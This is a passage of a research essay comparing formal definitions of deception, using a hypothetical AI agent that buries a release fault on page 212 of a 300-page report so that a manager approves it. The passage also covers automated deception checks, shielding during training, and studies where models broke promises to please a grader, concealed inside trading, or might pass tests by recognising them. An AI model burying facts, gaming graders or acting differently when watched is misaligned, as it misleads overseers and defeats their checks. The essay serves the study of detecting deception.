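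The looser wording seems right for the long report, but it classifies too many other cases as deception. Suppose again that 30% of releases are faulty, and that neither format carries a penalty. The manager would hold every release that came with a long report, so the agent sends the note to get approvals. If approval were certain, the long report would be just as good for the agent, so the agent counts as intending the approvals. The other two conditions for deception also hold on the 1.5% of releases where the manager misses a fault in the note. On those releases, the looser wording counts the agent as deceiving her, even though it sent the clearest message it could.

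The third row is probably the most realistic, because condensing 300 pages into one takes work. An agent that wants to avoid this work would send the long report even if approval were certain, so by the simple test it doesn't intend the approvals. But the agent has two reasons for its choice, like Louis in the second version of the bomb story. If the modeller treats the saved effort as an outcome, Halpern's smallest set contains both the approvals and the saved effort, and the agent intends both. A modeller who checks only the manager's decision would conclude that the agent doesn't intend the approvals, even though it gains more from the long report than the agent in the first row does.

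The result also depends on the alternatives, because Halpern compares an action only with those in a chosen reference set. In one of his examples, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. The person saves George. Compared with doing nothing, this shows an intention to save George but not to protect the shoes. The intention to protect the shoes appears only if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, which Halpern calls the "moral" action.

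In the release example, the note corresponds to the moral action. If the modeller compared the long report only with silence, the agent would not count as using the report to gain approvals, because silence gets every release approved and the long report gets 99% approved. The choice of baseline therefore affects this definition through the intention test. It doesn't affect the second condition as written, which a false belief can meet even if the recipient would have had it anyway.

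### A sender who chooses a noisy channel

Unlike the submarine crew, which had to put up with the noise, the agent chose a format in which the manager notices 5% of faults over one in which she notices 95%. Someone who defends the agent by saying that it, like the crew, sent a true message that got lost on the way would need to account for this difference.

Choosing the noisy channel is not enough for deception, though. Suppose the agent's payoff were the same as the manager's, minus 0.6 if it writes a note. Its payoff would then be 0.77 − 0.6 = 0.17 for the note and 0.23 for the long report. It would send the long report, and the manager would miss just as many faults as before. But this agent wants her to hold faulty releases. It isn't trying to bring about a mistaken approval, so it resembles the submarine crew.

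What makes the original agent different is that it benefits when the message fails to get through. This seems a sensible place to draw the line for deception, but it leaves the manager without protection from a sender who finds clear writing too much trouble. Halpern has a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness, that doesn't require intention. It takes the extra probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative action and reduces it if the alternative would have cost more:

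blame = (extra probability) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

Here *N* sets how much cost reduces blame. A larger *N* makes cost count for less, and *N* must be greater than the cost of any available action. The manager approves a faulty release 19% of the time with the long report and 1% of the time with the note, so the long report raises the probability of approval by 0.18. For the original agent, the note has the lower cost, so the agent's blame is the full 0.18. For the well-meaning agent, with *N* set at 1, blame is 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072.

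The probabilities don't have to be the agent's own. In Halpern's example, a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings would be judged by the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them. By the same reasoning, an agent that assumed managers read every page would be judged by how much they actually read. Some legal standards also don't require intent.

Cohen would not call the long report deception, whatever the agent intended. He considers a medical consent form with so much detail that it predictably leaves the patient with false beliefs, and classifies it as manipulation because it "defies common sense" to call the whole truth deception. On his account, deceivers give a person's judgment false data, while manipulators interfere with how the judgment works. He also requires that a falsehood directly cause the false belief, and no complete disclosure can meet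 that condition.

Cohen's distinction fits a patient overwhelmed by detail better than it fits the manager. If she stops at page 40, she still reasons soundly from the pages she has read. The problem is in her data, as in Cohen's account of deception, but the data are missing rather than false. Whether a case counts as deception or manipulation matters to Cohen because he thinks deception is wrong unless something justifies it, while much manipulation needs no justification.

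### Two oddities about belief

When the manager approves a release after a long report, she puts the probability of a fault at 19.2%. Under the acceptance test, she nevertheless counts as believing "there is no fault", because she does what someone certain there was no fault would do. She would count as believing it at any fault probability below 25%, the point at which she stops approving.

Her belief can also disappear without any change in her information. If the penalty were 9 instead of 3, she would hold the same release, and so would no longer count as believing that it was sound. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure. But their approach lets an evaluator work from what she would do, without asking for her probabilities.

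The other oddity is that the third condition doesn't always protect a sender who is honestly mistaken, as it should. It protects the umpire because the umpire's call depends on where the ball seemed to land, but the agent's format doesn't depend on anything it knows about the release. An agent might compile its reports from test logs and be convinced that every release is sound, without realizing that a line on page 212 describes a serious fault. It would choose the same format with or without a fault, so it counts as not believing that the release is sound, just like an agent that knows about the fault.

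This happens in the war game as well. A strong signaller can see that it is strong, but it would defend either way, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. This doesn't affect the verdict on the war game, because deception arises only when the signaller is weak. In the release example, however, the third condition is always met as a result, so only the intention test protects a sender who has made a mistake.

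### An automatic check for deception

Because all the conditions concern behaviour, a program can test them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* includes such a program, the deception check. It takes a game, the players' policies, a proposition and a reference policy for the sender. It then goes through every possible setting, meaning every way the chance events could turn out, and works out three things for each:

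- whether the sender intends to cause the recipient's decision, compared with the reference policy
- whether each player believes the proposition
- whether the proposition is true

If the conditions for deception all hold in any setting, the program labels the policy deceptive.

If the check were given the long report as the policy and the note as the reference, it would find a setting in which the release is faulty and the manager misses the sentence. One such setting, however rare, is enough for the check to label the policy deceptive. Suppose the manager noticed 94% of faults in the long report, against 95% in the note, and the long format lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.001. The agent would get 0.811 with the long report and 0.81 with the note, so it would choose the long report. The check would label that choice deceptive too, because it doesn't measure how badly a policy misleads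 people.

Sahbane and colleagues used the check to train agents by shielding, in which a monitor blocks unsafe behaviour during training. Training starts from a reference policy known to be safe. When the agent finds a policy that earns more reward, that policy replaces the reference only if it passes the check.

They compared this with path-specific objectives, a method that removes the sender's influence over the recipient's decision during training, so that the sender learns to optimize only for the direct effects of its actions. They tested both methods on the war game and on a second game with a number *X*, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender sees *X* and reports a number, and the recipient bets on the value of *X*. The sender usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more if the recipient bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The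 deceptive policy is to report the wrong number on those occasions. The recipient still does best to follow the reports because they are usually right.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

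Path-specific objectives fail in the betting game because the sender can earn something only by influencing the bet. Without that influence, every policy is equally good for the sender, and the recipient gets no information.

The release example would probably show a similar weakness, because removing the agent's motive to mislead does not give it a motive to be clear. Without its influence on approvals, the agent would choose a format only by cost. It would send the note when the long report costs more, the long report when the note costs more, and might send either when they cost the same. Shielding would keep the agent sending the note if it did so at the start of training, but somebody would first have to decide that the note was the safe policy.

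*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* presents these small experiments as a proof of concept. Both games have a single step and a fixed policy for the recipient, and anyone could work out the best policies without training. In a realistic problem, checking every setting may be impossible, so a larger system might have to check only a sample. It is also unknown whether shielding reliably finds good policies.

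### Skilled deception and what behaviour can show

Ward and colleagues accept that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour. Thormann objects more broadly to behavioural definitions because a skilled deceiver may behave exactly as an honest agent would. He argues that researchers therefore need to look at a system's internal states. He names the definitions by Tarsney and Dung, but his objection bears on any definition that infers belief and intention from behaviour.

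To show that such definitions confuse deception with error, he describes a chatbot that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, though there isn't one. The chatbot tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as evidence. Under Tarsney's definition the statement is deceptive, because it moves the user away from the truth. The 2023 definition handles this case better if the chatbot would have answered differently had it known there was no such emoji, because it then counts as believing what it says, like the umpire. But the third condition could not rule out deception by the agent that compiled its report from logs, so Thormann's complaint about error does apply to a sender whose choice doesn't vary with the facts.

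In his alternative, a belief-like state and a desire-like state together produce behaviour that would achieve what the system "wants" if what it "believes" were true. Different combinations of these states must produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has such states about room temperature. A system deceives strategically when it represents the truth, wants someone to believe otherwise or not to find out, and acts as it does because it represents that action as having this effect.

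This definition covers buried facts because it includes preventing someone from learning something. To count as deceptive, the agent would have to represent the fault, want the manager not to learn of it, and choose 300 pages because it expected her to miss the sentence. The log-compiling agent would not meet these conditions. However, researchers would need to find these states inside a model. Thormann reviews evidence that language models represent whether statements are true and what other people believe, but says it is not yet clear that such representations drive deceptive answers in the way his definition requires. He suggests looking for a representation of the recipient acquiring a false belief, then testing whether disrupting it makes the model worse at deceiving.

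A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that the intention test covers more than observed behaviour. An agent that writes 300-page reports to get approval and one that writes them because it follows a template may send identical reports for years. But they would act differently if approval were certain, and an experimenter may be able to test for that difference.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports experiments of roughly this kind. It studied whether models do what their developers want or what they think an automated grader will reward, which usually lead to the same behavior. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training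 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Ordinary observation would not have revealed how much the late version's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* comes closer to the release example. It has language models play a stock trader who has acted on inside information and is asked by a manager whether he received any. The prompt says either that the manager already knows or that she doesn't. When no money depended on the answer, one model's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher if the manager didn't know than if she did, and another's was 13 points higher. So the models' preferences depended partly on whether the manager could still be misled. The effect was much larger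 for positively framed questions (59 and 25 points) than for negatively framed ones (8 and 1 points).

The same work shows how hard it would be to run the approval test on a real model. When the experiment changed whether concealment was advantageous, the models did poorly on checks of whether they had registered the change, so comparisons across these conditions are hard to interpret. An evaluator who tells an agent that approval is certain would need to know that the agent has registered this.

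The agent may also realize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues gave their models the new beliefs through training partly because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test. They quote one model's statement that it should side with users because graders will reward that. Likewise, an agent that recognized the approval test could keep sending 300 pages to make it look as though it was not seeking approvals. If it would have switched to the note outside a test, it would still have deceived the manager under the 2023 definition, but the evaluator would record a pass. Thormann's objection is therefore a stronger objection to behavioural tests than to the definition itself, and it is a good reason to study a model's internal states as well.

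## Sobel's definition: comparing a message with a clearer one

To apply the intention test, an evaluator has to work out what the agent would have done if approval had been certain. Sobel's definition, in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), doesn't require this step. Under this definition, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the recipient with beliefs closer to the truth. In the release example, the other message is the one-page note.

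### Words, beliefs and payoffs

In the basic model, the sender sees the true state of the world and sends a message. The recipient hears the message, forms beliefs and makes a decision. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is a list of possible states. Such a message is true if the list includes the true state, and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth if the list contains only the true state. A student who scored 40 in an exam and reports "somewhere between 30 and 50" tells the truth but not the whole truth.

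An observer who knows the facts and the language can determine all this without knowing anything about the recipient. Deception, however, depends on the recipient's beliefs, and damage depends on the recipient's payoff. A message is damaging if another message would have led the recipient to a decision with a higher payoff for them in the true state.

A message can have one of these properties without the others. Letters of recommendation often exaggerate, but if readers discount the exaggeration correctly, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive the patient but spare them pain. If a manager would approve a release even knowing it had a fault, nobody could deceive her about faults under the acceptance test. Under Sobel's definition somebody can, although the deception does her no damage.

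### Diluted beliefs

Suppose the true state is θ and the sender sends the message *m*. Write µ(θ | *m*) for the probability that the recipient gives to θ after hearing *m*. The message is deceptive if there is another message *n*, which would have given θ some chance of being true, such that

µ(· | *m*) = *w* × µ(· | *n*) + (1 − *w*) × ρ

The weight *w* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ stands for beliefs that give the true state zero probability. The recipient's beliefs after *m* are therefore a weighted average of what she would have believed after *n* and beliefs that rule out the truth. Because ρ adds nothing to the probability of the true state, *w* equals that state's probability after *m* divided by its probability after *n*. If *w* is 0.25, the recipient is a quarter as confident in the truth as she would have been after *n*.

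Sobel proves that the definition is equivalent to a test using likelihood ratios. Each state's ratio is its probability after *m* divided by its probability after *n*. The message *m* is deceptive if the two sets of beliefs differ and no state has a lower ratio than the true one. Sending *m* instead of *n* then reduces the true state's probability by at least as large a proportion as any false state's.

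This doesn't guarantee that the deceptive message is worse for the recipient. Suppose a release can be sound, have a minor fault or have a serious fault, and this one has a serious fault. A clear message would lead the manager to assign a probability of 0.6 to a serious fault, 0.2 to a minor fault and 0.2 to a sound release. A vaguer message leads her to assign 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, which is an equal mixture of the beliefs she would form from the clear message and certainty that the release is sound. The vaguer message is therefore deceptive.

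But suppose she is deciding whether to apply a patch, and she gains 5 from applying it if the fault is minor and loses 1 otherwise. After the clear message, the patch is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so she applies it and loses 1. After the vaguer message, it is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so she does not apply it and loses nothing.

Sobel calls a message strongly deceptive if another message would have raised the recipient's probability for the true state and lowered her probability for every false state by the same proportion. The vaguer message about the patch isn't strongly deceptive, because the clear one would have made a minor fault seem more likely. A strongly deceptive message is damaging whenever it changes the recipient's best decision, whatever her payoffs are. With an ordinary deceptive message, the recipient is guaranteed to do at least as well with the clearer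 message only for certain kinds of decision, such as those where each state has one right action and every other action has a payoff of zero.

Sobel's *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (2023) turns this into a family of definitions, each matched to a kind of decision. The manager's choice between approving and holding, with a fixed gain of 1 and a fixed loss of 3, is an example of what Sobel calls persuasion preferences. When the release is faulty, the worse of two sets of beliefs is the one that gives a higher probability to the release being acceptable. Because the example has only two states, ordinary and strong deception are also equivalent in it. A message is deceptive if another message would have led the manager to assign the truth a higher probability.

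Under Sobel's definition, if the number of messages is finite, the sender always has one that isn't deceptive. A message is deceptive only if another would lead the recipient to assign the truth a higher probability, so the message that leads to the highest probability can't be deceptive. The definition also implies that nobody can deceive a recipient whose beliefs stay the same whatever message arrives.

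The second result protects a manager who throws away every report unread, although she then averages only 0.20 per release. It doesn't protect a manager who reads notes but never opens long reports. The probability she assigns to a fault stays at 0.2 after a long report, but a note would have changed it, so an agent that chooses to send the long report deceives her.

### A report that the manager only partly hears

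For simplicity, Sobel assumes that there is exactly one way to describe each set of states, while noting that natural language isn't like this. The release example involves two descriptions of the same fault, but the basic model treats them as a single message, "this release has a fault". That message is the whole truth and the manager hears it perfectly, so if she believes it, her probability of a fault rises to 1. No other message could make her belief more accurate, so the long report isn't deceptive. A modeller gets the same result in a causal game by drawing an observation edge from the fault to the manager.

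Sobel also sketches an extension in which the recipient may hear something different from what the sender sent. It adds a probability ν(*m′* | *m*) that the recipient hears *m′* when the sender sends *m*. His examples are people who speak different dialects, and a model of military feints in which the enemy sees only a noisy sign of how an army has divided its forces. The same extension works for unread pages. The sender can then expect a message to produce an average belief:

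average µ(θ | *m*) = sum over *m′* of ν(*m′* | *m*) × µ(θ | *m′*)

When a release is faulty, the manager either notices the fault and moves to 1, or notices nothing and stays at 0.2. The averages are:

- 300-page report: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24
- one-page note: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96

The weight is 0.24 / 0.96 = 0.25. The remaining 0.75 is on certainty that the release is sound, which gives the correct probability of "sound": 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.76. The long report is therefore deceptive. It is also damaging, because on faulty releases the manager averages −2.85 with the long report and −0.15 with the note.

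These averages describe what the sender can expect. The manager never has a belief of 0.24. If she did, she would approve every faulty release, because 0.24 is just below her cut-off of 0.25, but she actually holds back one in twenty. An evaluator should therefore work out the damage from her decision after each message she might hear, and then take the average.

Averaging also gives a better result for the note. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a note was deceptive whenever the manager missed the line. Under Sobel's, the agent hasn't deceived her even on the one faulty release in twenty where she misses the fault, because it chose the clearer of its two formats.

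Sobel mentions that one could judge lies, too, by what the recipient hears. If a recipient who notices nothing counts as hearing "this release is sound", the long report would be a lie for 95% of faulty releases, even though every sentence in it is true.

Sobel says that where the sender and recipient see things differently, the probabilities in the formula should reflect the sender's view of how the recipient will respond. An agent that sincerely expected the manager to read all 300 pages would think the formats equally clear, so it wouldn't count as deceiving her, however many faults she missed. This is a serious gap if the aim is to cover predictable inattention, including inattention the sender could have foreseen but didn't. An evaluator could close the gap by using measured reading rates instead of the sender's expectations, as with Halpern's measure of blame.

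### Too much deception

With only two states, every message except the clearest is deceptive. Suppose the agent could also phone the manager, and that she would then register a fault 99% of the time. Her average probability of a fault would be 0.992 after a call and 0.96 after the note, so the note becomes deceptive as well. Sobel says the definition may permit "too much" deception, because so many alternative beliefs would make a given message deceptive.

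The problem also affects sound releases. If the manager updates fully by Bayes' rule and notices no fault, she puts the probability that a release is sound at 0.988 after the note and 0.808 after the long report. A long report on a sound release therefore counts as deceptive under Sobel's definition, with a weight of 0.82, although there was no fault to bury and she approves the release after either message.

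The clearer message doesn't have to be true. Suppose a false alarm about lost customer data would guarantee that the manager realized the release was faulty. An honest note about the fault would then count as deceptive, because the lie would have given her a more accurate belief about it. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) describe a similar problem, where recipients who expect exaggeration may discount a literally true message and end up misled.

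Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that broader functional definitions have a related problem, because they can classify perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. His main target is Brian Skyrms's definition. Sobel's framework partly avoids this problem, since he proves that if the sender and recipient have the same interests, no message the sender uses in equilibrium is damaging, though such a message may still be deceptive.

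The simplest remedy would be for an evaluator to ignore weights above a cut-off, such as 0.9. The weight is 0.25 for the long report compared with the note, and 0.97 for the note compared with the telephone call, so the evaluator would object only to the long report. Sobel doesn't propose a cut-off, and a fixed one would be crude, since a small loss of confidence can matter a lot when a fault is dangerous.

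If the definition requires damage as well as deception, the sound releases no longer count, because the manager makes the same decision with either format. (The US Federal Trade Commission's policy on deception similarly requires material impact.) But the note is still both deceptive and damaging on faulty releases, where the manager would average −0.03 with a telephone call and −0.15 with the note.

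The definition also makes no exception for senders who find the clearer message too expensive to send. In one of Sobel's examples, a highly able worker could prove their ability to employers but finds the proof too expensive, and so sends the same signal as everyone else. This counts as deceptive because the revealing message was available. The well-meaning agent would also be deceiving the manager if it found a note too much effort to write, even though it wanted her to know about faults.

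Sobel's narrower category, the bluff, does take account of the sender's payoff. A bluff is a deceptive message that would have been worse for the sender than some other message if the recipient had already known the truth. The agent's long report is a bluff, because a manager who knew of the fault would hold the release whatever the format, and the agent's payoff would be 0.1 higher if it sent the note. The well-meaning agent isn't bluffing. But the category misses the same case as the simple intention test. If sending the note reduced the original agent's payoff more than sending the long report, the report wouldn't be a bluff, although the agent would gain even more from the manager's ignorance.

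Costs matter more directly to anyone who wants to enforce the definition. Sobel warns that restrictions on deception can harm both sides if disclosure is expensive enough to drive firms out of business. Even when firms survive, a clearer message can cost more than it is worth. If a note costs the sender 0.6 to write, requiring one gains the manager only 0.54 per release.

Bertomeu and Cheynel compare penalties for untrue statements with penalties for deception. In their model, the sender wants the recipient to hold a high opinion of something and has to use a language that fits the facts imperfectly. Raising the penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration, but it also makes the sender follow the imperfect language more closely, so the recipient learns less. Raising the penalty for deception makes messages more informative. It also increases exaggeration, but predictably, so the recipient can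 discount it. Bertomeu and Cheynel measure deception by the gap between the recipient's belief and the sender's, so they don't need a clearer message for comparison.

A penalty for untruth would have no effect on the agent, since neither of its formats contains a false statement. A penalty for deception could lead it to choose the note. The agent gains 0.08 per release from the long format, and one release in five is faulty, so a penalty above 0.4 for each faulty release reported in 300 pages would be enough.

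The definition's most important limit is probably that it depends on which messages count as available. If a company template allows only 300-page reports, or if the agent can't condense its findings into a page, the agent has nothing clearer to send and so deceives nobody under the definition. If telephoning isn't a normal way to report faults, an evaluator might leave the call out, and the note would again be the clearest message. Sobel takes the set of messages as given, just as the causal definitions take the diagram as given, so somebody else has to decide what the agent could reasonably have sent. That decision is harder when a message carries several facts, because making one more prominent can make another easier to miss.

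An evaluator can at least test a proposed alternative. They could write a one-page version of the report, give it and the original to different groups of readers, and compare how many in each group notice the fault. They wouldn't need to know why the agent chose the original.

### When the manager expects burial

Under Sobel's definition, the agent deceives the manager even if she knows that long reports hide faults from her. Sobel distinguishes rational beliefs, which correctly take account of the sender's strategy, from accurate beliefs, which give the true state a probability of 1. Someone with rational beliefs can still be wrong about a particular case.

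Full updating by Bayes' rule makes little difference. A manager who expects burial and notices nothing puts the probability of a fault at 0.192. On faulty releases, the average probability she assigns to a fault is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.192, or about 0.23. With an unexpected note, that average would be at least 0.95, because she would notice the fault 95% of the time. Equilibrium reasoning doesn't determine what she would believe if she noticed nothing in such a note, but the gap is too large for this to affect the verdict.

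Sobel shows that in some other games, where messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can check them, the same equilibrium outcome can be deceptive or not depending on how the recipient would interpret a message that nobody sends.

He also discusses why a recipient might put up with deception she expects. In some equilibria she knows that certain messages will mislead her, but she can avoid this only by ignoring all messages, and then she would lose the useful information too. The manager is in this position, since ignoring the long reports would reduce her average payoff from 0.23 to 0.20.

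Sobel quotes a different view from the economists Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani. They define deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them, and they say false beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the sender's actual strategy. In their model of costly lying, senders exaggerate and informed recipients correct for it, so the sender deceives only credulous recipients who take the messages literally.

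On this view, the agent deceives the overconfident manager, who thinks she would notice 95% of buried faults, but not a manager who knows that she misses 95% of them. The view therefore covers an important case that the 2022 causal definition left out. But it doesn't help the manager who understands her position and can't do anything about it.

*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) also measures deception against what the recipient expects. A sender deceives by departing from the equilibrium strategy in a way that distorts the recipient's beliefs. An agent that always buries faults is doing what the manager expects, so it isn't deceiving her. Suppose instead that the agent normally puts faults on page 1, where she notices 95% of them, and one day moves a fault to page 212. The average probability she assigns to a fault is then 0.06 instead of 0.95, which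 counts as deception even though burying every fault does not.

One of Eilat and Neeman's examples shows how much their definition allows. A state is good with probability one third, and a recipient wants to act only if the probability that it is good is at least one half. The sender always wants the recipient to act. If the penalty for deception is infinite, the sender's best plan is to send the "good" message in every good state and in half of the bad ones. The recipient then puts the probability of a good state at exactly one half, and acts. Half of those actions are mistakes, yet by Eilat and Neeman's definition the sender has deceived nobody, because it followed the expected strategy. Under Sobel's definition, the "good" message is deceptive in every bad state where the sender uses it, because the other message would have revealed the truth.

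Eilat and Neeman defend their approach by pointing out that a recipient who doesn't believe the sender can't be fooled. That is true of someone who has stopped listening, but the manager is still listening. She knows how many faulty releases she approves but not which ones, and a note would usually have told her.

Biologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, say that the signal was deceptive at first because it made males expect a mate and not a predator. Once the males have adapted, the signal correctly rules out the possibility that the area is empty, and leaves the relative chances of mate and predator unchanged. Fallis and Lewis accept that it is then "sneaky" but not deceptive.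 They compare it with turning over one of three cups that might hide a ball and finding nothing, which raises the probability for each remaining cup, including the wrong one, without misleading anyone.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* assigns probabilities to a fictional version. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. After the adapted male sees a flash, these become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If a predator is there, its probability has doubled, so the male's belief has moved towards the truth. Whether the flash is deceptive under Sobel's definition depends on which signals the predator could send. If it can only flash or stay dark, and a dark area is always empty, the flash is not deceptive because it is the most revealing signal available. If the predator could also give a signal that only predators use, the mating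 flash is deceptive, with a weight of 1/3.

A commenter on the post gives a case that the clearer-message comparison handles particularly well. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful, and one third want to send the seeker the wrong way. The object is north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks away from the object. A measure based only on the probability of the true state would count this as an improvement. Under Sobel's definition, the message is deceptive with a weight of 1/2, because "north" would have raised the probability of north to 2/3.

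Fallis and Lewis allow for deception at equilibrium. They require that the signal move beliefs away from the truth and that the sender benefit in a way that makes this no accident. Whether the long report meets these conditions depends on what counts as the signal. If the signal is the report itself, it doesn't mislead the manager, because on average over faulty releases it raises her probability of a fault. But on the faulty releases where she notices nothing, full updating lowers her probability from 0.2 to 0.192, and the agent chose the format because it gets approvals. If the signal is what she hears, those releases meet both conditions, although the change in her belief is tiny.

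In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis give a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead its victim. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a related proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, in which a signal's meaning depends on the situations where sender and recipient have a common interest. The mating flash then means "mate", even if a third of the flashes come from predators. The agent and the manager have a common interest when a release is sound, because both want it approved. On this approach, a report in which she notices no warning would mean "this release is sound". That would be false for every faulty release where she missed the warning, however well she knew the agent's habits.

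## Regret and belief misalignment: comparing the recipient before and after

Sobel's definition requires someone to decide which clearer messages the agent could have sent. An evaluator can avoid that decision by asking what the recipient believed before the message arrived and whether the message left her worse off. The baseline is then no message at all.

Regret, in its original version, can compare the recipient's payoffs before and after a communication, and belief misalignment compares her errors about the facts. Neither measure classifies the 300-page report as deceptive. If a language model stands in for the manager, the report can look as informative as the one-page note.

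### A decision problem that includes the recipient's beliefs

The regret measure comes from *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), which gives four reasons for not judging a speaker only by whether each statement is true. Some omissions are unavoidable because nobody can say everything, and true statements can mislead. A false statement can bring someone with a mistaken belief closer to the truth, and a less accurate message can lead someone to a choice that better suits her own goals.

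In their example, Sam is selling a house and Luca must decide whether to sign up for a viewing. Sam chooses what to say about features such as the bedrooms. Luca updates his beliefs and takes the action that then looks best. Abdulhai and colleagues model Sam's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of someone who acts in steps without seeing everything that matters. What makes it a "communication POMDP" is that Luca's beliefs are part of the situation Sam is acting on. It has six parts:

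| Symbol | Meaning | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| S_S = S × B_L × Π̂_S | The facts, the recipient's beliefs, and how the recipient assumes the sender chooses messages | Fault or no fault, the manager's probability of a fault, and her view of the agent's habits |
| A_S | The sender's possible messages | Note or long report |
| T_S | How the situation, including the recipient's beliefs, changes after a message | Her probability goes to 1 if she notices the fault and otherwise stays at 0.2 |
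| r_S | The sender's reward | 1 for an approval, minus 0.1 for the long format |
| Ω_S | What the sender sees, which is the recipient's action | Approve or hold |
| O_S | The rule that links her beliefs to her action | Approve if the probability of a fault is below 0.25 |

A modeller can represent inattention by writing into T_S that a sentence on page 212 changes the manager's beliefs only one time in twenty.

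Regret is the payoff the recipient loses by listening:

regret = Σ E[r_L(*s*, *a*⁰)] − Σ E[r_L(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the true state and r_L is the recipient's reward. The action *a*⁰ is what she would do on her prior beliefs, and *a* is what she does after hearing the sender. E means the expected value, and the sums run over the steps of the interaction. The formula above follows Abdulhai and colleagues' explanation that positive regret means the sender was deceptive, negative regret means the sender was altruistic, and zero means neutral, although their published formula subtracts in the opposite order.

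An evaluator can choose what goes into r_L. "Task" regret uses the recipient's payoff, and "belief" regret uses the accuracy of her beliefs.

### The long report as a favour

With no message, the manager approves a faulty release and gets −3. As before, she averages −2.85 after the long report and −0.15 after the note. Her task regret is therefore:

- 300-page report: −3 − (−2.85) = −0.15
- one-page note: −3 − (−0.15) = −2.85

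The line between deception and altruism is at zero. Both figures are negative, so the agent counts as altruistic towards a manager who goes on to approve 95% of the faulty releases. The measure ranks the note far ahead of the long report, but it doesn't classify the long report as deceptive.

Different numbers wouldn't change this result. If the manager misses the sentence, she does what she would have done anyway, and if she notices it, she does better. So a complete disclosure can't leave her worse off than silence, however rarely she notices the fault, unless she misses it and the disclosure falsely reassures her.

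Task regret also does not count some plain lies as deceptive. If the agent writes "this release has no fault" and the manager believes it, she approves the release and gets −3. She would have done the same without the message, so her regret is zero. The false alarm about lost customer data, which made an honest note count as deceptive under Sobel's definition, scores even better. It persuades her to hold every faulty release, so its regret is −3, and no message could be more altruistic by this measure.

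Belief regret correctly counts the first lie as deceptive, because the lie moves her probability of a fault from 0.2 to nearly 0, about 0.2 further from the truth. It still does not count the false alarm as deceptive, because she ends up correctly believing that the release is faulty. Abdulhai and colleagues intend this, since two of their four reasons concern inaccurate statements that help. Yet a manager might reasonably want an agent that never lies to her, even for her own good, and neither version of regret can represent that preference.

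Belief regret doesn't catch the buried fault either. On faulty releases, the long report raises her average probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.24, so her belief regret is −0.04.

### How well regret matches people's judgements

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on 50 people. Each person rated the deceptiveness of ten scenarios, from 1 to 5, for each of three situations: a house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between colleagues. That made 1,500 interactions in total. The speakers' choices came from the formal model, and a language model turned them into natural text. The table shows the correlation between each measure's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

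| Measure or rater | House sale | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Combined regret | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LLaMa | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Google Bard | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Belief regret matched people's ratings better than task regret in every scenario, so people seem to care more about what a speaker does to someone's beliefs than about how much worse that person does at the task. The combined measure matched the ratings better still, but some of that improvement may come from fitting. Its weights were set by regression on the same ratings, so it could not do worse than either part alone, and the paper reports no test on separate ratings. The language-model raters did badly, but they date from 2023 and show little about what a current model could do.

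The paper leaves open whether a message is deceptive if the recipient's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect her decision. A long report can do the reverse if the manager learns 40 minor facts from the first 40 pages and misses the only one that should have changed her mind.

### Belief misalignment

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, from an overlapping team, measures the beliefs directly. (The website for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists it as *Deception in Dialogue*.) It describes the world as a list of *k* facts, each true (1) or false (0). The sender can say each fact is true, say it is false, or leave it out.

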